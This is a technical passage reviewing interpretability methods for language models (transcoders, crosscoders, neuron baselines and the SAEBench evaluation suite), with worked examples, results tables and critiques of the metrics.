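$$\hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_D^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert y^l - \hat{y}^l \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

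If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders need a latent in each layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use one, which makes the graph shorter. But cross-layer transcoders are larger. For a 36-layer model, they need 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. Even for GPT-2 Small, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 latents across 12 layers.

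### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads several activations together and gives each latent a single coefficient for all of them. If $m$ runs over the layers or models, then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_E^m x^m + b_E\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W_D^m z + b_D^m$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert_2$$

Each latent therefore has one decoder direction $d_i^m$ per layer or model, and the penalty grows with the combined length of these directions.

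Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders in 2024 for two purposes. The first is to avoid learning the same feature repeatedly across layers, since the residual stream carries many features forward almost unchanged. The second is to compare models to find out what fine-tuning changed, a task known as model diffing. If a latent's decoder vector is long in the fine-tuned model but has almost zero length in the original, the latent seems to represent something that fine-tuning created.

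| Design | Reads | Predicts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation | Finding what an activation contains |
| Transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output | Tracing computation through a layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs of all MLPs | The outputs of all MLPs | Tracing computation through the whole model |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations | Comparing layers or models |

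### Why the reconstruction scores don't compare

FVU divides the error by the variance of the target, so changing the target changes the score. Suppose the residual stream entering an MLP has a variance of 99, the MLP's output has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A skip transcoder with an error of 0.3 has an FVU of 0.3. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to the skip connection turns the skip transcoder into a transcoder for the residual stream, because the stream after the MLP is the stream before it plus the MLP's output. The latents and the error stay the same, but the target's variance is now 100, so the FVU drops to 0.003.

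The tasks also differ in difficulty, because an SAE trained on an MLP's output only has to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder for the same MLP has to predict that output from the MLP's input. When there are several layers, the total error also depends on how each layer's error is weighted, since the layers with the largest activation norms would dominate an unweighted sum.

Comparing the rise in the model's loss avoids some of this, provided that each method replaces the same amount of the model. Replacing one MLP's output is a very different intervention from replacing every MLP. Paulo and colleagues made the fairest comparison, which is between an SAE and a transcoder that have equal width and L0 and supply the same output at the same layer.

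### Transcoders against SAEs on the same MLP

"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" compares SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders trained on the MLPs of Pythia 160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders trained on three larger models. All used TopK and 8 billion tokens of training data. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from 40 passages on which it fired. These passages covered the full range of activation strengths, which is stricter than showing only the strongest ones. The same model then used the descriptions in two tests. In detection, it judged whether a latent fires on a new passage, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fires. The table gives fuzzing accuracy and the rise in loss at 32 active latents.

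| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Detection scores improved by similar amounts. The descriptions of transcoder latents also stayed more accurate when the latents fired weakly, which suggests that these latents keep one meaning over more of their activation range. The interpretability result looks solid because it is based on about 500 latents per network and the effect went in the same direction on four models.

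The result for the model's predictions depends on the skip connection. On Pythia 160M, plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23% with 32 active latents and 1.46% with 64, more than the SAEs did at either setting. (The increase should shrink with more active latents, so training noise probably affected these figures too.) Part of the improvement therefore comes from moving some of the MLP's work out of the latents and into the skip connection, a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret.

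Sparse probing and absorption scores were about the same for both designs, although the absorption results were noisy. The study compared transcoders only with SAEs on MLP outputs, not with the more common SAEs on the residual stream, and it left out SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure, which could not be adapted. It also did not use transcoders to trace circuits, which is the main reason to train them.

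### How the L1 penalty invented differences between models

Early crosscoders had latents that seemed to represent features found only in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce such latents even when the base model has the feature too.

The first cause is shrinkage. The penalty applies separately to a latent's contribution to each model, so, as in the ReLU autoencoder, its best contribution to each is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a feature has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Its latent contributes 1.5 to the chat model and nothing to the base model, so chat training appears to have created the feature, although the base model already had a weaker version.

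The second cause affects features that are equally strong in both models. Suppose the strength is 2 in each. The crosscoder can represent the feature in two ways:

| | One shared latent | One latent per model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to each model | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 penalty | 3 | 3 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

A crosscoder's training loss is the same whether it represents a shared feature with one latent or with a separate latent for each model, so any small difference in when the models use the feature can lead to separate latents. A researcher would then find one "base-only" latent and one "chat-only" latent for a feature that the models share. Neither reconstruction error nor the L1 penalty would reveal the mistake.

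Minder and colleagues check for both faults with a method called latent scaling. After training, they take a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple for the base model is near zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. In the first example above, the base model's multiple would be a fifth of the chat model's, and in the second the two would be equal.

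BatchTopK training helps with both problems. It has no penalty on size, so it doesn't push weak contributions to zero, and a shared latent counts once toward the limit on active latents, while two separate latents count twice. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both problems were severe in the L1 crosscoder and much milder in the BatchTopK one. The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. The fixed limit may also favor merging two slightly different features into one shared latent, since this lowers the count too, and that could hide a real difference.

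### Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU

Cross-layer transcoders have mostly used JumpReLU, whose sparsity penalty covers all layers together, so training can assign more latents to the layers that need them. TopK controls L0 exactly but gives every layer the same number of active latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines exact control with flexible allocation by ranking the latents of all layers in a single list for each token and keeping the top $K$. It ranks latents by their pre-activation times the combined length of their decoder directions, which is the size of what each latent would write to the model.

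Four versions were trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers. The TopK versions allowed 360 active latents per token, an average of ten per layer. A latent counted as dead if it did not fire in about 8 million tokens.

| Rule | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
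| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | not given | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metrics in the last two columns, which score attribution graphs. The transcoder doesn't reproduce each MLP's output exactly, so the graph includes an error node for every layer and token to hold the difference. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the prediction. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction, traced along whole paths, that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. It is lower than the completeness score because errors can enter at each of the many layers along a path.

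Most of the improvement in FVU over JumpReLU comes from TopK. Sharing the budget across layers reduced FVU by only another 0.6 points, though it also raised the replacement score by 0.04. Zhuo and colleagues found that the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, with FVU above 40% in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had ten latents. With the shared budget, layer 16 had about 14 latents and the last layer had fewer than one. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine.

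This version of JumpReLU had clearly trained badly, with 41% of its latents dead and an L0 that stuck at 452 when the target was 360. *Jumping Ahead* found few dead JumpReLU latents in SAEs, so it is too early to conclude that JumpReLU is a poor choice. It is hard to tune, though, which is a real disadvantage because every run of a large cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute. BatchTopK may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a separate activation threshold for each latent using only the batches in which it fired, which made the thresholds used after training too high for rare latents. The original BatchTopK SAE used one threshold for all latents.

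A larger concern is that both graph scores reward small errors, and a graph can have small errors without following the model's own steps. For example, a latent in layer 3 can write directly to the output of layer 20 even if the model computes that output from something in layer 15, so the graph would omit a step. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents under the shared budget although it was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with an argument by Lange and colleagues (2026) that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

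### Neurons as a baseline

All these comparisons are between learned dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski instead asked whether a transcoder improves on the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin also co-wrote the 2025 paper in favour of transcoders.

Most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

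$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When $g_i$ is large and positive, $a_i$ is close to $g_i u_i$, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on $u_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in magnitude, the neuron responds most to the direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ in the positive case and $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ in the negative case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They keep the strongest 32, 64 or 128 units on each token and set the rest to zero. This makes an MLP in Gemma 3 4B a narrow transcoder with 20,480 latents that needs no training.

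Pruning alone works badly, with high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. The researchers then multiplied the pruned output by a matrix trained to reduce both FVU and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With this correction, the neurons had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but much higher FVU, and the pattern held across models. Adding a skip connection and further terms closed some of the FVU gap but did not improve KL divergence.

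The two metrics can disagree when much of the variance lies in directions that later layers don't use. Suppose an MLP's output has a variance of 9 in one such direction and 1 in a direction that later layers do use. A method that reconstructs the first direction exactly but misses half the variance in the second has an FVU of 0.05. A method that misses the first direction entirely but reconstructs the second exactly has an FVU of 0.90, yet it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Training on reconstruction error favours the first method. If transcoders spend many of their latents on variance that doesn't affect the predictions, as Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude, then a better position on the sparsity-fidelity frontier may be weak evidence of how well a transcoder explains the model's behaviour.

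The neurons had one advantage in this test because their correction was trained on KL divergence itself, which standard transcoder training doesn't include. Giving the transcoders the same matrix and the same training would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the neurons. This advantage can't explain the loss of the lead on FVU, at least.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. They count a latent as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't happen by chance. The table shows results for layers two-thirds of the way through several models.

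| Model | Neuron-like share of latents | Their share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, width 131,072 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The share of firings was lower for the smallest Qwen model (47%) and for two cross-layer transcoders (49% and 38%). It was close to zero in early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

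Three further tests suggest that the neuron-like latents account for most of the transcoder's ability to imitate the MLP. The first compares the slopes of the transcoder and the MLP, meaning how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two sets of slopes was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like latents alone also reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05.

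The second test compared pairs of transcoders trained identically except for their random starting values. At a width of 32,000, about 9,800 latents reappeared in the second run, of which 7,600 were neuron-like. At a width of one million, 22,000 reappeared, and nearly half of them were neuron-like. That total is about the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative signs are counted separately. Making the transcoder 30 times wider therefore added relatively few latents that reappeared in a second run.

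The third looked at how far latents moved during training. In a TopK transcoder, neuron-like latents ended up unrelated to their random starting directions, whereas the others kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. This could mean the other latents are partly arbitrary. The evidence is weaker for JumpReLU, where most latents that still fired had moved a long way, whether or not they resembled neurons. When the encoder was initialized with neuron directions, the share of latents that had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, so the amount of copying depends partly on initialization.

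### Where transcoders still win

Transcoder latents are much better than neurons at representing specific, rare word pairs, such as "social security" or "prime factors". Researchers tested 1,500 pairs on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they selected the latent and the neuron that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the two words. The passage that most strongly activated the selected unit contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons.

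This difference was barely visible in the probing results. A classifier using several neurons at once could tell the pairs apart with an AUC of about 0.99. (AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) A high probing score therefore doesn't show that any unit represents the concept. The same caution applies to the neurons' success on 113 other probing tasks, where a single neuron matched or beat a single transcoder latent on average in all eight models.

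Not every transcoder does well on word pairs. On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder passed the strongest-passage test for 2.6% of pairs and a Matryoshka version passed for 21.7%, although their AUCs were about the same. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed for 20.1%. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLPs into many small ones and runs only a few on each token, so it has far more neurons than a dense model that uses a similar amount of compute.

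Transcoders also separated meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active in layer 22, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into clean latents for the colour. In a broader test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten passages for each of two units and had to match another passage to the correct unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the passages came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages covered the full range of activations. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

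Rankings of transcoders should therefore include thresholded neurons, split by sign, as a baseline and report KL divergence alongside FVU. The case against transcoders is strongest for the late layers of dense models. The study used base models of up to 27 billion parameters and included no human evaluation, and its test of slopes covers only small changes to the input. In its preliminary results on cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which is consistent with the worry about skipped steps.

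### The Goodfire argument

In the same month, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, made a broader case for neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. If he is right, researchers have been studying a second model, the SAE, when they could have read the original network directly.

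Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken this as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, since it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, one language-model neuron detects "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He also reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99 to 100% with the same model size and training data.

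For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each sign of a neuron as a separate unit, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. He estimates that about 90% of these units have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in a review on his blog, thezvi, that the 90% isn't directly comparable to the result of a 2023 OpenAI project led by Cammarata, which could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, though some readers compare the two. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. A closer comparison is Cammarata's new audit of GPT-2 XL, reported by the Hindustan Times, in which he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four points, so the criterion for deciding that a neuron has one meaning matters more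 than sampling error.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay judges this too loosely. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and says that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because a patient observer can find something in common among almost any set of examples. The description "V shapes" makes predictions that we can test on new images. A chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains how a neuron might have come to respond to both, but they are still two different things. Nanda also worries that even good descriptions of neurons can't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may play a different role when it fires with others.

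*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of the argument about definitions by looking at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence that a neuron's effect in a given context is usually readable. A neuron could still have different effects in different contexts, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

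Another problem is how many neurons a model needs on each token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that its sparsity figures come from one mixture-of-experts model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in that model's chosen experts raised its loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

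Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, so 21.5% is roughly 4,600 neurons per layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept at most 128 units per layer, but they used a learned correction and did not limit the loss as strictly. A Gemma Scope transcoder for the same model uses about 41 latents in a late layer, also without that strict limit. Even if every neuron has one clear function, accounting for nearly all of the model's performance on a single token would require examining nearly 290,000 neurons across all layers.

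## What does SAEBench test, and which design does best on it?

SAEBench applies the same eight tests to every SAE, whereas researchers who propose a new design usually choose their own measures. Karvonen and colleagues presented the final version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, with scores for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. At commonly used sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests, but the ranking changed with L0, width and the language model.

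The tests fall into four groups. Loss recovered, plotted against L0, measures reconstruction. Autointerp measures whether people could understand the latents. Sparse probing and absorption measure whether latents match known concepts. RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP measure disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. Simpler methods beat SAEs at several of these tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues include those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria. On one consumer graphics card, the full suite takes just under two hours for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, plus two and a half hours of setup that can be reused for later SAEs.

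### Sparse probing and absorption

Sparse probing asks whether one latent, or a handful, can detect a concept that people have labelled. There are 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task works as follows:

1. Run 4,000 training texts, cut to 128 tokens each, through the language model and the SAE. Average each latent's coefficient over the tokens of a text.
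2. Pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples.
3. Train a logistic regression classifier on those $k$ numbers alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

The suite uses $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, and the main results use $k$ = 1. The choice of $k$ matters when an SAE has split a concept across several latents. Suppose half of the test texts are in French, split equally between news and novels, and the SAE has one latent for French news and another for French novels. Either latent alone misses half of the French texts and scores 75%, while the two together score 100%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents and got 72% with one latent and 85% with five.

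The same kind of probe on raw entries of the residual stream scores 65%. All the SAEs in the 2025 study clearly beat that, but their scores were close together, so the test does little to separate designs. It also examines at most 35 latents per SAE when $k$ is 1. The software's documentation, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, now lists a second version of the test, sae-probes. Chanin says it uses 113 datasets and fits the classifier more carefully.

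The absorption test uses the first-letter task again. The 2024 original deleted latents and watched the model's answer, but SAEBench checks which latents supply the first-letter direction, so its version works at every layer. Let $p$ be the direction of a linear probe for the letter, $z_i$ a latent's coefficient and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The main latents are those that sparse probing picks for the letter. On a word that the probe classifies correctly, if the main latents supply less of the direction $p$ than the activation contains, the score is

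$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{\text{other}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{\text{main}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}$$

where "other" covers the remaining latents that push towards the letter. If the main latents supply 3 units and the others supply 1, the score is 0.25. The score therefore counts partial absorption and absorption that several latents share. The charts show one minus the average, so that higher is better.

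With this change, the test no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbing latents. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (kubadvorak) compared the two approaches on whether a word is capitalised. A score based on directions found a single dominant substitute latent in 12% of cases, against 3% for random directions. The older deletion test found none among 727 words on Gemma-2-2B. The effect is small and concerns one property, but it is a reason not to treat the two scores as interchangeable.

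### Autointerp

Autointerp needs no labelled concepts, so it can cover far more of an SAE. It samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and uses the language model GPT-4o-mini twice for each. First, the model reads passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. These include the passages that activate the latent most and others that activate it less. Then the model gets the description and 14 new passages in random order: two that activate the latent most, two more that activate it, and ten chosen at random. The score is how accurately the model predicts which passages activate the latent.

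A judge that answered "no" every time would get about 71%, since ten of the 14 passages are random and a sparse latent will seldom fire on them. Chanin's control SAE with random weights scored 69%, while the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents scored 84%. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at around 70%, so a two-point gap between designs matters more than it would if the useful range started at zero.

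Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above MLP neurons on this test. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons do worse than learned latents when passages cover more than the strongest activations.

### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests edits. An SAE that separates facts about cities should let a researcher make the model believe that Paris is in Japan without changing its belief that people there speak French. The test encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the coefficients of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. It then scores two things:

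- **Cause:** how often the model now gives the new value of the target attribute, such as Japan for the country.
- **Isolation:** how often the other attributes, such as the language, keep their old values.

The final score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. In Chanin's runs, the 65,536-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, so its final score was 0.71. A supervised method that also learns its own directions reached 0.87, which gives a rough ceiling.

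The test selects latents automatically by training an on-off switch for each one on 7,000 examples. Half of these reward changing the target, and half reward leaving everything else unchanged. The test then measures the edit on 3,000 other examples. The entities are cities (with country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (with country of birth, field and gender).

RAVEL scores also depend on reconstruction quality. SAEBench replaces the model's activation with the decoded vector and leaves out the SAE's error, because adding it back made the scores slightly worse. An SAE with cleanly separated latents can therefore lose points for poor reconstruction. This may partly explain why RAVEL scores rise with L0.

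The unlearning test measures how well editing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge from a model. It selects latents that fire often on a collection of biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. The edited model then answers multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and from unrelated subjects such as geography and history. Questions count only if the unedited model answers them correctly in every ordering of the options. The test runs 16 combinations of settings, keeps those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated subjects, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among them, so the score is a best case. Gemma-2-2B was good enough at only one of the available unlearning test sets, which limits what the result can show.

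### Spurious correlation removal

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both SCR and TPP. These tests delete latents, which is stricter than steering. Steering a few important latents strongly can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many more, whereas deletion removes the concept only if the chosen latents contain all of it. Chanin has since found both tests too unreliable to recommend, so their results need more caution than those of the other tests.

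SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing:

1. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a classifier on male professors and female nurses only. It can succeed by reading either profession or gender.
2. Train a second classifier to detect gender, and use it to find the latents that carry gender.
3. Delete the top 20 of these latents from the SAE's output.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

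If gender has its own latents, deleting them forces the classifier to rely on profession, and its accuracy rises. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier gets 70% on the balanced set, the ideal one gets 95%, and deletion raises the biased one to 85%, then SCR is 15/25, or 0.6. An SAE can score badly because it spreads gender over so many latents that deleting 20 doesn't remove it all, or because it mixes gender with nursing, so deletion also removes information the classifier needs. In the second case, the score can be negative.

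To rank the latents in step 2, the test multiplies two numbers for each one:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-})$$

where $w$ holds the gender classifier's weights, and $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the latent's average coefficients on the two genders. The first factor measures how strongly the latent's output moves the classifier. The second removes latents that fire equally on both groups.

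SCR automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads the latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues tried the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role. Scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so SAEBench leaves it out, which saves money. A high SCR score therefore doesn't require a person or a model to be able to recognise the gender latents.

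The full test uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with positive or negative sentiment as the unwanted signal.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two overlapping labels, and few such datasets exist, but TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into classes. It trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, finds the latents that contribute most to each classifier, and deletes them one class at a time. Deleting the dentist latents, for example, should make the dentist classifier much less accurate without affecting the architect classifier.

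Suppose there are four professions. The table gives invented results for one SAE, as percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Latents deleted | Accountant classifier | Architect classifier | Attorney classifier | Dentist classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Architect | 1 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Attorney | 12 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Dentist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 35 |

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of classifier $j$ before any deletion and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after deleting the latents for class $i$. Then

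$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \ne j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The four numbers on the diagonal average 27.5 points and the other twelve average 2.5, so TPP is 25 points, or 0.25. The SAEBench paper reverses both subtractions, which would give good SAEs negative scores, but the published scores use the sign shown here. The latents for accountants and attorneys overlap, a clear problem that the average does not show. The dentist row alone would score 34 points, and the attorney row 15.

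TPP is also a difference rather than a ratio, so an SAE with small effects scores low even if it isolates concepts perfectly. A second SAE whose deletions lowered the accuracy of each class's own classifier by 8 points and left the others unchanged would score only 0.08. Such small effects are normal when a concept is spread over many latents. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents, Chanin measured a TPP of 0.045 after deleting 20 latents per class and 0.345 after deleting 500.

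In SAEBench, TPP uses five professions and five product categories. SCR and TPP each delete between 5 and 500 latents, and the main results use 20, few enough for a person to inspect. Both add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the deletion, so the deleted latents are the only change, unlike in RAVEL.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

The steps above imply that sparse probing and autointerp never use the decoder. Both depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction to the output. Sparse probing with five latents stayed at 86% and autointerp at 79%, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

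An SAE could therefore have excellent probing and autointerp scores and still be useless for editing a model. This may not matter to someone who only wants to monitor a model.

### The 2025 study

Karvonen and colleagues trained ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing SAEs. P-annealing is a ReLU design whose penalty changes gradually from L1 towards a count of active latents. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640, although some SAEs ended up with an L0 as high as 1,000. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Every SAE used the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

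This removes most of the training differences that made the 2024 papers hard to compare. But JumpReLU may still need longer training, since the paper that introduced it used 16 times as many tokens. The researchers checked TopK and ReLU SAEs during training and found that many scores had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. They did not report the same check for JumpReLU.

Training details can also reverse a result. In a December 2024 test version of the benchmark, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After the researchers improved their ReLU training, ReLU SAEs had the most. In their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a large share of dead latents, a training fault that lowered absorption because latents that never fire can't absorb anything.

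### How the ranking changes

At an L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. This ranking did not predict the results on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing, where Matryoshka led at an L0 of 40 to 200. It led by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. It had no such lead on the other two tests, autointerp and unlearning.

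The table shows where the ranking changes.

| Test | Model | Width | L0 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | Below 100 | BatchTopK first, Matryoshka fifth, ReLU last |
| Loss recovered | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 100 to 500 | Most designs about equal, p-annealing and ReLU behind |
| Absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 40 to 200 | Matryoshka first, ReLU last |
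| Sparse probing, one latent | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 40 to 200 | Matryoshka first or close to it |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | Above 200 | ReLU first |
| Disentanglement tests in general | Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | Above 200 | Matryoshka often not first |
| Disentanglement tests in general | Gemma-2-2B | 4,000 and 16,000 | 20 to 200 | Matryoshka's lead smaller or absent |
| SCR | Pythia-160M | All three | All | No advantage for Matryoshka |

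Sparse probing is the weakest of Matryoshka's five results. The conference paper lists it as a win, but the March 2025 update describes it as "near best". The best one-latent probing scores came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, a design that came last on five other tests. ReLU SAEs may do well here because the classifier in sparse probing sets its own threshold, so it can ignore a latent's weak, spurious firings. These firings raise L0 and are a known fault of ReLU SAEs.

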